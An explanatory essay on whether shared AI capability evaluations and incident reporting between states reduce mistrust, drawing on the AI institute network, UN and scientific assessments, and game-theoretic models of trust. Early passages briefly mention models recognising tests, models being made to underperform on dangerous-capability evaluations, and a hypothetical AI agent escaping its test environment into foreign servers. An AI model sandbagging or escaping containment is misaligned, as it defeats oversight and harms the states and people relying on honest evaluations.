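# Whether shared AI capability evaluations and incident reporting among states reduce mistrust

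## What states share about AI capabilities and incidents

Governments have begun to exchange information about advanced artificial intelligence. AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, compare methods across nine countries and the European Union and have run some tests together. Governments have also commissioned joint scientific assessments, and in September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for messages about AI incidents. One argument for such exchanges comes from the informational account, a theory that international institutions help states cooperate by supplying information that makes them less uncertain about one another. The question is whether a government fears another less after learning, from a joint test or a warning, what the other's AI can do or has done.

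*Mistrust* is a state's belief that another state would probably exploit its restraint rather than return it. For example, Country A mistrusts Country B if A promises not to use AI to attack foreign power grids and expects B to take advantage of that promise. A *confidence-building measure* is an agreed exchange of information or contact, such as a hotline between two capitals, meant to prevent misreading and escalation without limiting weapons. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside its authorised scope.

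A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do, such as finding flaws in software or completing a long task. The result depends heavily on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A model might fail a hacking task on one plain prompt but pass it with a code-running tool and a hundred attempts. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, summarises what the institutes agree on. It says evaluators may aim to measure best-case performance, which takes elicitation, or performance in expected real-world use, and should fit their methods to the aim. A government assessing a rival mostly wants to know the best case, but even that result shows only the minimum a model can do. The Independent International Scientific Panel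 on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 experts, warns that models may recognise when someone is testing them, and that humans could instruct a model to score lower on an assessment of dangerous capabilities.

### Capabilities, actions and intentions

A government can be unsure about what a rival's AI can do (capabilities), what it has done and on whose orders (actions), and what the rival would choose to do given the chance (intentions). Evaluations provide information about capabilities and incident notices about actions, but mistrust is a belief about intentions.

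Suppose countries A and B jointly test a model from a company in B and find that it can break into the software that runs A's ports. Before the test, A put the chance that B would exploit A's restraint at 20% and the damage at 10 on some scale, so it expected a loss of 2. The test raises A's damage estimate to 50 but doesn't change the 20%, so A now expects a loss of 10. A has better information and fears B more, but it mistrusts B exactly as much as before. If A had overestimated the model before the test, the results could have reduced its fear, but the 20% still might not have changed.

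Suppose an AI agent from state B escapes a test environment and enters servers in state A, and B warns A within hours. If A believes the warning, it can treat the intrusion as an accident and avoid retaliating, which is a large immediate benefit. B's intentions are harder to judge, because admitting an embarrassing failure seems like something a well-meaning government would do, but a government preparing an attack might send the same message as cover. Facts about capabilities and actions affect mistrust only through what states infer from them about motives, so how much shared tests and warnings build trust depends on how reliable those inferences can be.

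### Who holds the information

Governments can share only what they know about AI, and private companies hold most of that knowledge. Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, by the count that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13, so nearly nine in ten came from two countries that regard each other as rivals. This count presumably misses models that militaries or intelligence services build in secret. The Panel also finds that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mainly receive the testing data that developers choose to share. An American official who tells a Chinese counterpart what an American model can do may well be repeating a company's account of its own product.

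AI institutes close part of this gap. They gain access to models by law or by agreement. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), contrasts jurisdictions that lack legal guarantees of access with the EU's AI Office, which has them and can also request information from model providers and impose sanctions. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be careful about what it shares abroad, since the company can narrow its access next time.

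The same essay notes that only government bodies with clearance to handle sensitive information may conduct certain national-security evaluations. It also lists obstacles to sharing results, even among friendly institutes: commercial confidentiality, national security, mismatched mandates, and gaps in technical skill. These restrictions apply most strongly to the results that a rival would most like to see. Institutes can share a finding that a model writes poor Swahili much more easily than a finding that it can disable a particular kind of industrial controller.

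States share even less information about incidents. Under EU law, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain independent incident databases, which the Panel treats as the start of a practice that already exists in other high-consequence industries. A rival can learn from a public database that an incident happened, but the database doesn't oblige any government to warn another. It is also of little use in the first hours after an incident, when governments are most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

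Governments spy to learn what other states don't share. A state may well trust its own agents' findings more than what a rival volunteers, but it can seldom cite those findings without exposing their source. Two governments can therefore each know a good deal about the other's AI and still have no common set of facts to discuss.

### Exchange among partners: the Network

The main forum for AI institutes is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It is based on the Seoul Statement, a declaration of intent on AI safety science from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Signing the statement did not make a state a member. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Italy and Germany signed and looked like potential members, but in September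 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place for now.

The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya, the only African country. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the name and the United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which followed a further meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten members. Neither China nor Russia has ever been a member. The United States has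 remained one, and its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the Network's agreed practices under the new name.

The members mostly share evaluation methods. They agree that an evaluator should state the objective before starting, describe the elicitation, give uncertainty estimates and report enough for others to repeat the work. In 2026 they completed their first guidance document, which is for third-party evaluators who test models on behalf of others. They have also tested models jointly, and they announced the findings of their first joint exercise at the launch.

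The members have found it harder to settle how much of a result to disclose, which AISI listed as an open question in February 2026. The Canadian institute had proposed an answer by the Seoul meeting. AISI summarises it as openness about an evaluation's intent and method, combined with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber datasets and what they have learned about defeating a model's safeguards. They do so to prevent misuse and to keep test questions out of training data. These are good reasons that apply to publication in general, but withholding this material also prevents outside governments from checking the parts of an evaluation with the most military interest.

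Allies appear to share more sensitive material bilaterally. The UK and the US agreed to exchange staff, run joint tests on publicly accessible models and share information about AI risks and capabilities, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, and the UK and Canada followed with a similar partnership. The same essay reports that the 2024 plan for the Network included monitoring AI safety incidents around the world, but AISI's two accounts from 2026 cover evaluation practice and do not mention incidents.

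### Assessments that include rivals

Rival states meet in two scientific bodies. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report. In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, including China's, backed a "state of the science" report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in early 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, came out in February 2026. The contributors include Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

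Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one representative to the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, and more than 100 experts contributed. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content, which protects the science from government influence but also means that no government vouches for any of it.

The report is limited, second, by its sources. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) notes that the interim edition relied solely on published sources and had no mechanism for taking in classified or proprietary data. It adds that much of the most current evidence about frontier capabilities is proprietary, so such a report will tend to trail what the companies know. The 2026 edition is also a synthesis of scientific evidence. A Chinese or American analyst can learn from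 it how independent scientists weigh the evidence, which is useful for arguing in common terms, but not what the other government has in its laboratories.

The UN General Assembly created the newer body, the UN panel, in August 2025 without a vote. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may have the same nationality. They synthesise existing research in an annual report that does not prescribe policy. The resolution limits their work to the non-military domain.

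States had agreed on the panel's design, but they disagreed over its members, and seating experts from every side gave delegates another reason to suspect each other. In February 2026 the United States called a recorded vote on the appointments, which passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay and the United States voting against. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained. According to United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, its representative supported the panel in principle but had serious reservations about the expert Russia nominated, citing close links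 to Russian institutions and a possible conflict of interest.

The members who took office include two Americans, two Chinese, one Russian and one Iranian, with Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They released a preliminary report in July 2026, and their next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. The preliminary report leaves out military uses of AI and autonomous weapons, as the mandate requires, and also malicious uses of chemistry and biology in the military domain. These are large omissions for anyone who hopes the panel will calm strategic rivals, because its members may not discuss the uses that most worry defence ministries.

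The Network's members have access to unpublished test results, but all of them are partners, or at least not strategic adversaries. Rivals meet in the scientific bodies, where most of the evidence is already public. This is partly prudence, since few governments would show an adversary a list of weaknesses. But it means that the forums with the most new information to offer operate where mistrust is already lowest.

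### What the forums set out to do

Statements by and about these bodies often mention trust, but usually not trust between states. When the UK government announced the Network's new name, it spoke of public trust in AI, which it wants so that people and businesses adopt the technology. In the General Assembly, the British representative said that people would use the UN panel's reports only if they trusted its independence and rigour.

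The stated purposes are similar. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said in its mission statement that it intended to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared, science-based understanding of the risks of frontier AI, and the General Assembly wanted its panel "to promote scientific understanding". The UK institute's mission to minimise surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI is closer to security concerns, though it is about capabilities. The essay on the OECD's site claims that information-sharing enables countries to build trust, but it offers this as an argument for the institutes and gives no evidence.

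These stated purposes do not include reducing mistrust between states. They also include no way to measure whether the participants have come to trust one another more since the exchanges began, such as tracking changes in how officials rate a rival's likely conduct.

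## How information can lower mistrust between states

The argument that sharing AI evaluations and incident reports would build trust between governments rests on theories that political scientists and economists developed for trade, arms races and war. In those theories, information can help states catch a partner that cheats, which makes cheating less worthwhile, or recognise partners that don't want to cheat.

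### Keohane's inverted theorem

In *The Demand for International Regimes*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1982) asked why self-interested governments build international institutions. He focused on *regimes*, which are the principles, norms, rules and procedures that governments come to expect of one another in an area such as world trade. A government that wants a tariff cut could negotiate one directly, so it is puzzling that it would first put effort into negotiating a regime, which is itself an agreement.

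Keohane's answer starts from a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a factory's smoke does 100 of damage to the laundry next door, and a filter would cost the factory 60. If the law allows the smoke, the laundry can pay the factory 80 to fit the filter, and each ends up 20 better off. If the law holds the factory liable for the damage, the factory fits the filter at its own expense, so the smoke stops either way. Coase showed that bargaining produces efficient results like this when the law makes clear who is liable, everyone has perfect information, and making the deal costs nothing.

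In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) inverted the theorem to identify obstacles to agreement among states. If all three conditions held, governments could make each worthwhile deal as it came up and would not need regimes. Regimes can therefore help only where at least one condition fails. In world politics all three always fail, because there is no world government, information is expensive or unobtainable, and bargaining is slow and costly. Keohane examined what regimes can do about each of these obstacles.

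International agreements can do least about liability, since a sovereign state can always overturn a rule, but they can make breaking a promise more harmful to the state that breaks it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, a government that gave one partner a discriminatory deal violated the agreement. Other members could then justifiably retaliate, and the violator risked its interests on other trade questions.

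Regimes make bargaining easier by giving governments a regular place to meet and a secretariat to prepare the negotiations. Once the rules exist, each further issue is easier to settle, and a government can give way on one matter in return for help on another. But Keohane notes that when bargaining takes no effort and involves more than two parties, some of them may always find a better coalition than the current one, and the bargaining may never end.

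He considers providing information the most important function of regimes. His model is the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars. Suppose half the cars are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer will offer about $7,000, so an owner who wants $9,000 for a good car keeps it, and soon only bad cars are for sale. Buyers and owners of good cars would both gain from trading, but they don't because the buyers can't tell good cars from bad. States can miss good agreements for the same reason.

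### What a government needs to know about its partners

Keohane divides the problem of information into three parts. One is *asymmetric information*, where some parties know more than others and the less informed refuse deals because they expect to be cheated. A government faces this problem when it must judge a rival's AI from what the rival's companies choose to publish.

*Moral hazard* means that protection against a loss makes people less careful to avoid it. People with insured houses may take less care of them, and a bank that expects a rescue may lend recklessly. A warning channel for AI incidents could have a mild version of this effect if a government allowed riskier tests because it expected to be able to explain an accident to other states.

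In 1982, Keohane used the term *irresponsibility* for promises that a government can't keep once circumstances turn bad, and he put deliberate deception under the same heading. He adds that the states keenest to join an agreement may be those with the most to gain and the least to give. In his example of sharing research, weak states want to take part, but strong states have less reason to, and the enterprise fails without the strong ones. AI testing is vulnerable to the same problem because two countries produce most of the notable models.

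Regimes ease these problems by spreading information more widely and evenly. A secretariat can supply the same unbiased figures to every member, and agreed rules give members a standard for judging each other's conduct. Officials who deal with one another for years also learn how the other governments think, sometimes by reading confidential papers.

Keohane wrote that governments "need to know their partners, not merely know about them", which includes knowing their intentions, how badly they want the agreement and whether they would honour it when it hurt. The amount of talk is a poor guide to any of this, because diplomats train to convey exactly what they wish. Partners of a secretive government can't tell how committed it is, so they discount its promises. Keohane recalled that Thomas Schelling, an American theorist of strategy, asked in 1960 how the United States could prove it was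 not planning a surprise attack if the Soviet Union suspected one. Telling the truth would not be enough, because the Soviets would need some way to authenticate it.

By Keohane's standard, joint tests of AI models mostly yield knowledge *about* a partner, but such knowledge can still lower mistrust by exposing cheating. Suppose a state gains 3 a year while both it and its partner keep an agreement, 4 a year while it alone cheats, and 2 a year once both have stopped complying. Compared with complying, cheating gains the state 1 in each year before the partner notices and loses it 1 in every year after. The state is therefore ahead by only 1 when the losses start if the partner notices after one year, but by 5 if the partner takes five years. Faster detection makes cheating less rewarding, so the partner has less reason to expect it, even if it thinks no better of the other state's motives.

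Shared information can lower mistrust between states only if it covers what they have promised. Regular inspections of data centres might expose a breach of a limit on their size, but exchanging testing methods would not expose a breach of a promise not to interfere with foreign power grids.

Keohane drew his cases from trade, money and oil, and his theory gives limited reason for optimism about states that barely cooperate now. He borrowed from the economist Oliver Williamson a model of competing firms in which communication and cooperation reinforce each other. The firms can settle at a high or low level of both, and conditions must improve much more to raise them from the low level than to keep them at the high one. If states behave the same way, a few exchanges between Washington and Beijing could leave the relationship unchanged, while the same exchanges among allies help sustain existing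 cooperation.

### The security dilemma

In Keohane's setting each state is tempted to cheat, but two states can also end up in an arms race when both would prefer to hold back. This happens in a *security dilemma*, where the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Edward Grey, Britain's Foreign Secretary when the First World War began, later blamed the war partly on this process, saying each side had read the other's arms purchases as hostile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, trace the same fear back to the ancient Greek historian Thucydides, who thought that Sparta's alarm at Athenian power made war between them inevitable.

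A small example shows how much trust a state needs before it can afford restraint. Let two states each choose whether to restrain their military AI or race ahead. These are the payoffs to a state that would rather return restraint than exploit it:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

If a trustworthy rival restrains itself, an untrustworthy one races, and the rival is trustworthy with probability *p*, then restraint has an expected payoff of 4*p* and racing has one of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3. A state that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being trustworthy expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though it would most prefer mutual restraint. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up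 with 2 instead of 4.

Facts about capabilities don't change *p*, but they can change this threshold. Suppose a joint test shows that the rival's model is less dangerous than the state feared, so that restraint while the rival races is worth 1 rather than 0. The required probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and a state that thinks its rival is as likely to hold back as to race can now choose restraint. If the test instead shows that a lead in AI is worth more than anyone thought, so that racing against a restrained rival is worth 3.5 rather than 3, the required probability rises from 2/3 to 0.8. Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive the general result that the more a state gains by striking first, or loses by being struck first, the less mistrust it takes to break the peace.

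### Signals that separate trustworthy states from the rest

The other way to reach the threshold is to raise *p*. Suppose the rival can take some visible step, such as letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory, and that 90% of trustworthy states would take it but only 30% of untrustworthy ones. A state that began at 0.5 and sees the step should revise its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

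0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

This is above 2/3, so restraint is now the better choice. If the step were easier and 80% of untrustworthy states would take it too, the same formula would give 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53, and the state would keep racing. The trustworthy rival is equally open in both cases, but its openness is weaker evidence of trustworthiness when more untrustworthy states would do the same. Information therefore reduces mistrust when it distinguishes trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones.

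Adding more weak signals does not solve the problem, because the signals are unlikely to be independent. A government that has decided to look friendly will presumably send all of them. If they were independent, six signals of the 90-and-80 kind would be enough to raise the belief above 2/3.

A state also learns from a rival's silence. If the rival declines a step that 90% of trustworthy and 30% of untrustworthy states would take, the state's belief that the rival is trustworthy drops from 0.5 to 0.125. Beforehand, the state expects to see the step with a probability of 0.6, which would raise its belief to 0.75, and silence with a probability of 0.4. Weighted by those chances, the two possible beliefs average exactly 0.5. Under Bayes' rule this is always true, so a state that follows the rule can't expect in advance that new evidence will, on average, make it more trusting. The chance to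 take such a step should, on average, raise trust in trustworthy states and lower it in the others. If a programme of shared evaluations never made any participant look worse, the other states would learn very little from it about that participant's intentions.

### Kydd's model of reassurance

The numbers for each signal in the example above were assumed. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked when states would choose to behave so differently. His answer relies on *costly signals*, acts that a state with hostile aims would be less willing to take. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

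In each of the model's two rounds, both states choose at the same time whether to cooperate. The first round is a smaller or larger version of the second. Cooperating in the first round exposes trustworthy and untrustworthy states to the same loss if the other side exploits them. An untrustworthy state also gives up the chance to exploit its partner immediately, which a trustworthy state doesn't want to do. It may still cooperate if the possible gain in the second round is large enough to justify waiting.

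The earlier payoffs can show this. Give the untrustworthy state 4 for racing against a restrained rival and 3 for mutual restraint, keep the other values, and start each side at a belief of 0.5. Suppose each state takes restraint in the first round as proof of good intentions and racing as proof of bad ones. The expected totals over the two rounds are:

| Size of first round relative to second | Trustworthy: restrain first | Trustworthy: race first | Untrustworthy: restrain first | Untrustworthy: race first |
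|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| Equal | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Three times | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 11 |

When the first round is half the size of the second, even an untrustworthy state does better by restraining itself, so restraint doesn't show that a state is trustworthy. When the first round is three times the size of the second, restraint is too risky even for a trustworthy state. When the rounds are equal, only a trustworthy state restrains itself, so each state learns whether the other is trustworthy. With these numbers, that happens whenever the first round is between two-thirds and twice the size of the second.

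If the states start with much less trust, a belief of 0.2, the first round has to be between 0.22 and 0.29 times the size of the second. This range is lower and much narrower. Kydd's most optimistic conclusion is that, however suspicious two trustworthy states may be, some first step is small enough for them to risk and large enough for an untrustworthy state to refuse.

Calling the signal "costly" is slightly misleading, because if the other side also cooperates, both states are immediately better off. The signal works because it carries a risk that a trustworthy state accepts more readily than an untrustworthy one. Most of the material that AI institutes exchange, such as advice on reporting uncertainty, carries hardly any risk of that kind. A hostile government could share it without giving up an advantage, so by Kydd's reasoning sharing it is a weak signal of trustworthiness.

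### Kydd's model in the laboratory

*Offensive realists*, who hold that states can't know each other's intentions and have to plan for the worst, doubt that Kydd's window exists in practice. They argue that almost every cooperative step is either too risky for a frightened state to take or so safe that a hostile state will copy it. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tests this disagreement in an experiment with people playing for money.

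The experiment had 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University in Indiana, and produced 8,046 observations. The software paired players at random and made each either benign or hostile. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for exploiting the partner, $0.33 if both defected and nothing if the partner exploited them. A hostile player earned $1 for exploiting the partner and $0.67 if both cooperated, with the other payoffs unchanged. Players knew their own type and the probability that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round paid between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. Between the rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a further $0.50 and stated how sure they were.

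The results support Kydd's mechanism. Benign players accounted for fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. Players also trusted a cooperative partner more when the stakes had been higher. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate, as the model predicts.

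Benign pairs cooperated far less often than the model predicts, though. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that every benign pair will cooperate in the second round. When all levels of trust are pooled, the highest observed rate was just over 40%. Where players had a two-thirds chance of meeting a benign partner, the rate peaked at 54%, even though a rational benign player in that position should have cooperated without any reassurance. At the lowest level of trust, 60 to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. Initial suspicion mattered much more than Kydd had claimed.

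Some of this was pessimism. In conditions where benign players would have done better to cooperate in the first round, 43.4% of them defected. For example, when trust was high and the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second, cooperation earned $0.91 on average and defection $0.65. After seeing a partner cooperate, these defectors raised their trust by 0.189, compared with 0.254 for players who had cooperated. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states but may describe how some people behave.

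Yoder and Haynes accept that their figures, which come from students, may understate cooperation among policymakers. In other respects, the laboratory conditions were more favourable than those governments face. The players knew the exact odds that a partner was benign and the value of each outcome, and no government knows either about another's AI programme. The players also signalled by taking a real risk with money, and a government that only reads a rival's test report has weaker evidence than that. I would therefore treat the 54% as closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

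### When both sides can see the misreading

The discussion so far has assumed that each state sees the other's actions correctly. Real governments misread each other, and the effect of a misreading depends on who knows about it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model two states that take turns moving first. The second state responds to what it sees the first do, but with some probability it mistakes restraint for racing. A normal state wants to respond to restraint with restraint, while a bad one always races.

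Taking turns helps if misreadings are rare. With the payoffs used above, a state that moves first gets only 2 from racing, because its rival will see the move and answer it. This lowers the belief needed to make restraint worth the risk from 2/3 to 1/2. The required belief rises to 0.56 if the rival misreads restraint one time in ten, and to 2/3 if it does so one time in four, when moving first no longer has any advantage.

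Now suppose the two states, A and B, interact repeatedly. Both are normal, each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is bad, and the chance of a misreading is 5%. A restrains itself, but B mistakes this for racing. By Bayes' rule, B now puts the chance that A is bad at about 90%, so B races on its next turn.

What happens next depends on whether A knows that B misread its move. If it doesn't, A sees B racing for no apparent reason. A allows for a possible mistake, but still raises its estimate of the chance that B is bad from 30% to about 81%, and races on its next turn, as B expected. Both then race permanently, although both would have preferred peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a *conflict trap*, and they show that private misreadings can cause one even when they are very rare.

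If A can see that B misread its move, A knows that even a normal B would now race. B's racing is therefore no evidence that B is bad, and A's estimate stays at 30%. A restrains itself again on its next turn, and B has a 95% chance of reading the move correctly. If it does, B knows that A is normal, because a bad state never restrains itself. When misreadings are public, two normal states eventually settle into peace with probability 1.

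This is a strong argument for information that both sides know they share. A joint test with a common record gives both governments the same facts, and each knows that the other has them, which is not true of secret intelligence, however accurate. The record should ideally include each side's interpretation of events too, because the damage in the example came from A not knowing what B thought had happened. If a government asks its rival "was that an attack?", the rival can correct the mistake before responding to its consequences.

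This is harder in practice than in the model. The model assumes that A can observe B's misreading directly, but a real government would have to take B's word for it, and a hostile B could claim a misunderstanding as an excuse for racing. The model also lets a state mistake restraint for racing but not racing for restraint. It therefore leaves out a rival that secretly trains a dangerous system while appearing to hold back, which may be the larger worry for AI.

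Greater accuracy isn't enough by itself either. In another version of the model, each state remembers only its rival's latest opening move. Peace then breaks down and returns in cycles, and the share of time spent in conflict doesn't shrink to zero even as misreadings become extremely rare. When misreadings are rarer, a state that does misread its rival is more convinced that the rival is hostile, and the two take longer to try peace again.

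### The realist objection and relative gains

All these arguments assume that states will act on a favourable belief once they have one. The political scientist John Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argued that states can't safely do so when their survival is at stake. He accepted that institutions might discourage cheating in economic affairs. But cheating on a military agreement might destroy a government's partners, rather than just cost them money as cheating on a tariff agreement does. In his later work he assumed that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, which would make trust a poor substitute for armed strength. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, counters that this assumption is either untenable or too weak to support Mearsheimer's conclusions, depending on how one reads it.

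The disagreement seems to depend partly on how much a restrained state loses when its rival races. Under the payoffs above, a restrained state that gets −10 rather than 0 in that case needs to be 92% sure that the rival is trustworthy. If it gets −100, it needs to be 99% sure. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't rule out restraint, but a large enough loss nearly does. Kydd's remedy is to begin with steps whose failure a state could survive. Whether that works for AI depends partly on whether governments can find such steps, and partly on how much damage a hidden lead could do, which nobody knows.

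Realists also point to *relative gains*, a problem that the political scientist Joseph Grieco made central to this debate. A state may turn down an exchange that benefits it because the exchange benefits its rival more. Suppose that sharing test methods is worth 2 points to A and 5 to B, which gives B a lead of 3. If A subtracts half a point for each point of B's lead, the exchange is still worth 0.5 to A, and it should accept. If A subtracts a full point, the exchange is worth −1, and it should refuse. Better information about who gains what could make the refusal firmer. Keohane had already conceded in 1984 that governments may resist mutually beneficial cooperation if it helps others more.

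In a direct reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995) called the divide between security and economic issues illusory and the question of relative gains muddled. They cited research, which they admitted was at an early stage, as evidence that institutions sometimes matter. They also noted that five years earlier Mearsheimer had predicted that NATO, the Western military alliance, would soon decline. NATO still existed in 1995, but an alliance's survival is weak evidence on whether institutions can reconcile rivals.

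AI supports the point that the divide between security and trade is blurred, since a model that finds flaws in software is useful to both a bank and an army. This blurring could make security cooperation as easy as trade, but it could equally make defence ministries fear commercial exchanges that used to be harmless. A government may then refuse to share even a routine test method because of what else it could be used for.

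States could get around this problem by designing an exchange that leaves the balance between them unchanged. The political scientist Robert Jervis suggested to Keohane that states in conflict might insure each other against disasters, so that no disaster could alter their relative positions. Keohane wondered whether the states left better off would pay. An even exchange of AI test results would avoid that difficulty because both sides would hand over their results at the same time. But they would first have to agree on what each result was worth, and the state with the stronger models would usually have more to reveal.

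## What disclosure reveals to a rival and what it costs

The state with the stronger AI models has more to reveal, but its rival may learn little about its aims. Suppose state B publishes a test in which its newest model found hundreds of flaws in common software. B could use the model to repair those flaws or to break into foreign networks. If 95% of peaceful states and 95% of hostile states with B's resources would build such a model, then by Bayes' rule the result gives B's rival, state A, no reason to change its belief about B's motives.

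### Telling military from civilian use

Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, sorts technologies by two properties. One is *distinguishability*, or how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on physical features, how much of their development the two uses share, how owners deploy them, and how quickly an owner can convert one into the other. For example, a spy can tell a battleship from a cargo ship because the battleship has large guns and heavy armour.

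*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Where integration is high, inspectors checking one thing are likely to see others. An inspection of a civilian drone factory could confirm that nobody there was building armed drones, but could also show a rival how many other military drones the country could make in wartime.

The two properties give four combinations, with different prospects for arms control:

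| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range ballistic missiles: the best prospects | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them |
| **Wide use** | Warships and aircraft: states rely on spying or restricted inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements over almost every one in the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is spread throughout a country's armed forces and industry. Nuclear technology falls outside the zone because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to look closely, but they learn little there about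 tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they also recognised that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which gave Moscow less reason to attack.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military model can be the same kind of file as a civilian one, produced by the same training and run on the same chips. Its owner can switch it from repairing software to attacking software by changing its instructions. To judge a system's purpose, a rival would need access to its inner workings. That access could expose many other secrets, because banks, laboratories and armies use similar systems.

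This forecast depends on what states want to limit. Inspectors must separate military from civilian use only if an agreement treats the two differently. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have made cheating easier to spot but done great economic damage. A cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model would also make cheating easier to spot, but would do similar economic damage.

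Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could instead agree on how they behave. For example, two governments could promise not to send AI agents into each other's power grids. The victim can observe a break-in without seeing the model responsible, though it may struggle to identify who did it. But a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### Whether conduct reveals intentions

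Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour offers a reliable basis for judging what it intends. On his view, an American analyst could not safely infer China's intentions from its political system or its record of cooperation, and a Chinese analyst would have the same difficulty with the United States. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief he based on the article, concludes that this uncertainty draws great powers into the security dilemma and could lead to arms races, crises and possibly wars.

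A government can lie about its plans, and even an honest government can't bind its successors. A state that admits foreign testers this year may have a different leader in five years, and the model it is training now could still be in use then.

Many scholars disagree with Rosato. Four of them, including Andrew Kydd, replied in the same journal in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). Kydd had already given one answer in his model of reassurance, in which an act can separate trustworthy states from others if hostile states would be less willing to take it. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who compares theories of how states judge their adversaries, calls a related idea the "behavior thesis", which holds that observers infer intentions from costly actions other than building weapons, such as withdrawing from a foreign military intervention or joining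 a binding international organisation.

A state's response to an AI test might give a rival evidence of its intentions. Suppose state A thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival, state B, is peaceful. B lets foreign testers examine a model before release, and they find that it can help to sabotage power stations. That result alone doesn't change A's estimate, but B then delays the release at a large commercial loss. If 60% of peaceful states would do this and only 20% of hostile ones would, A's estimate should rise to 75%.

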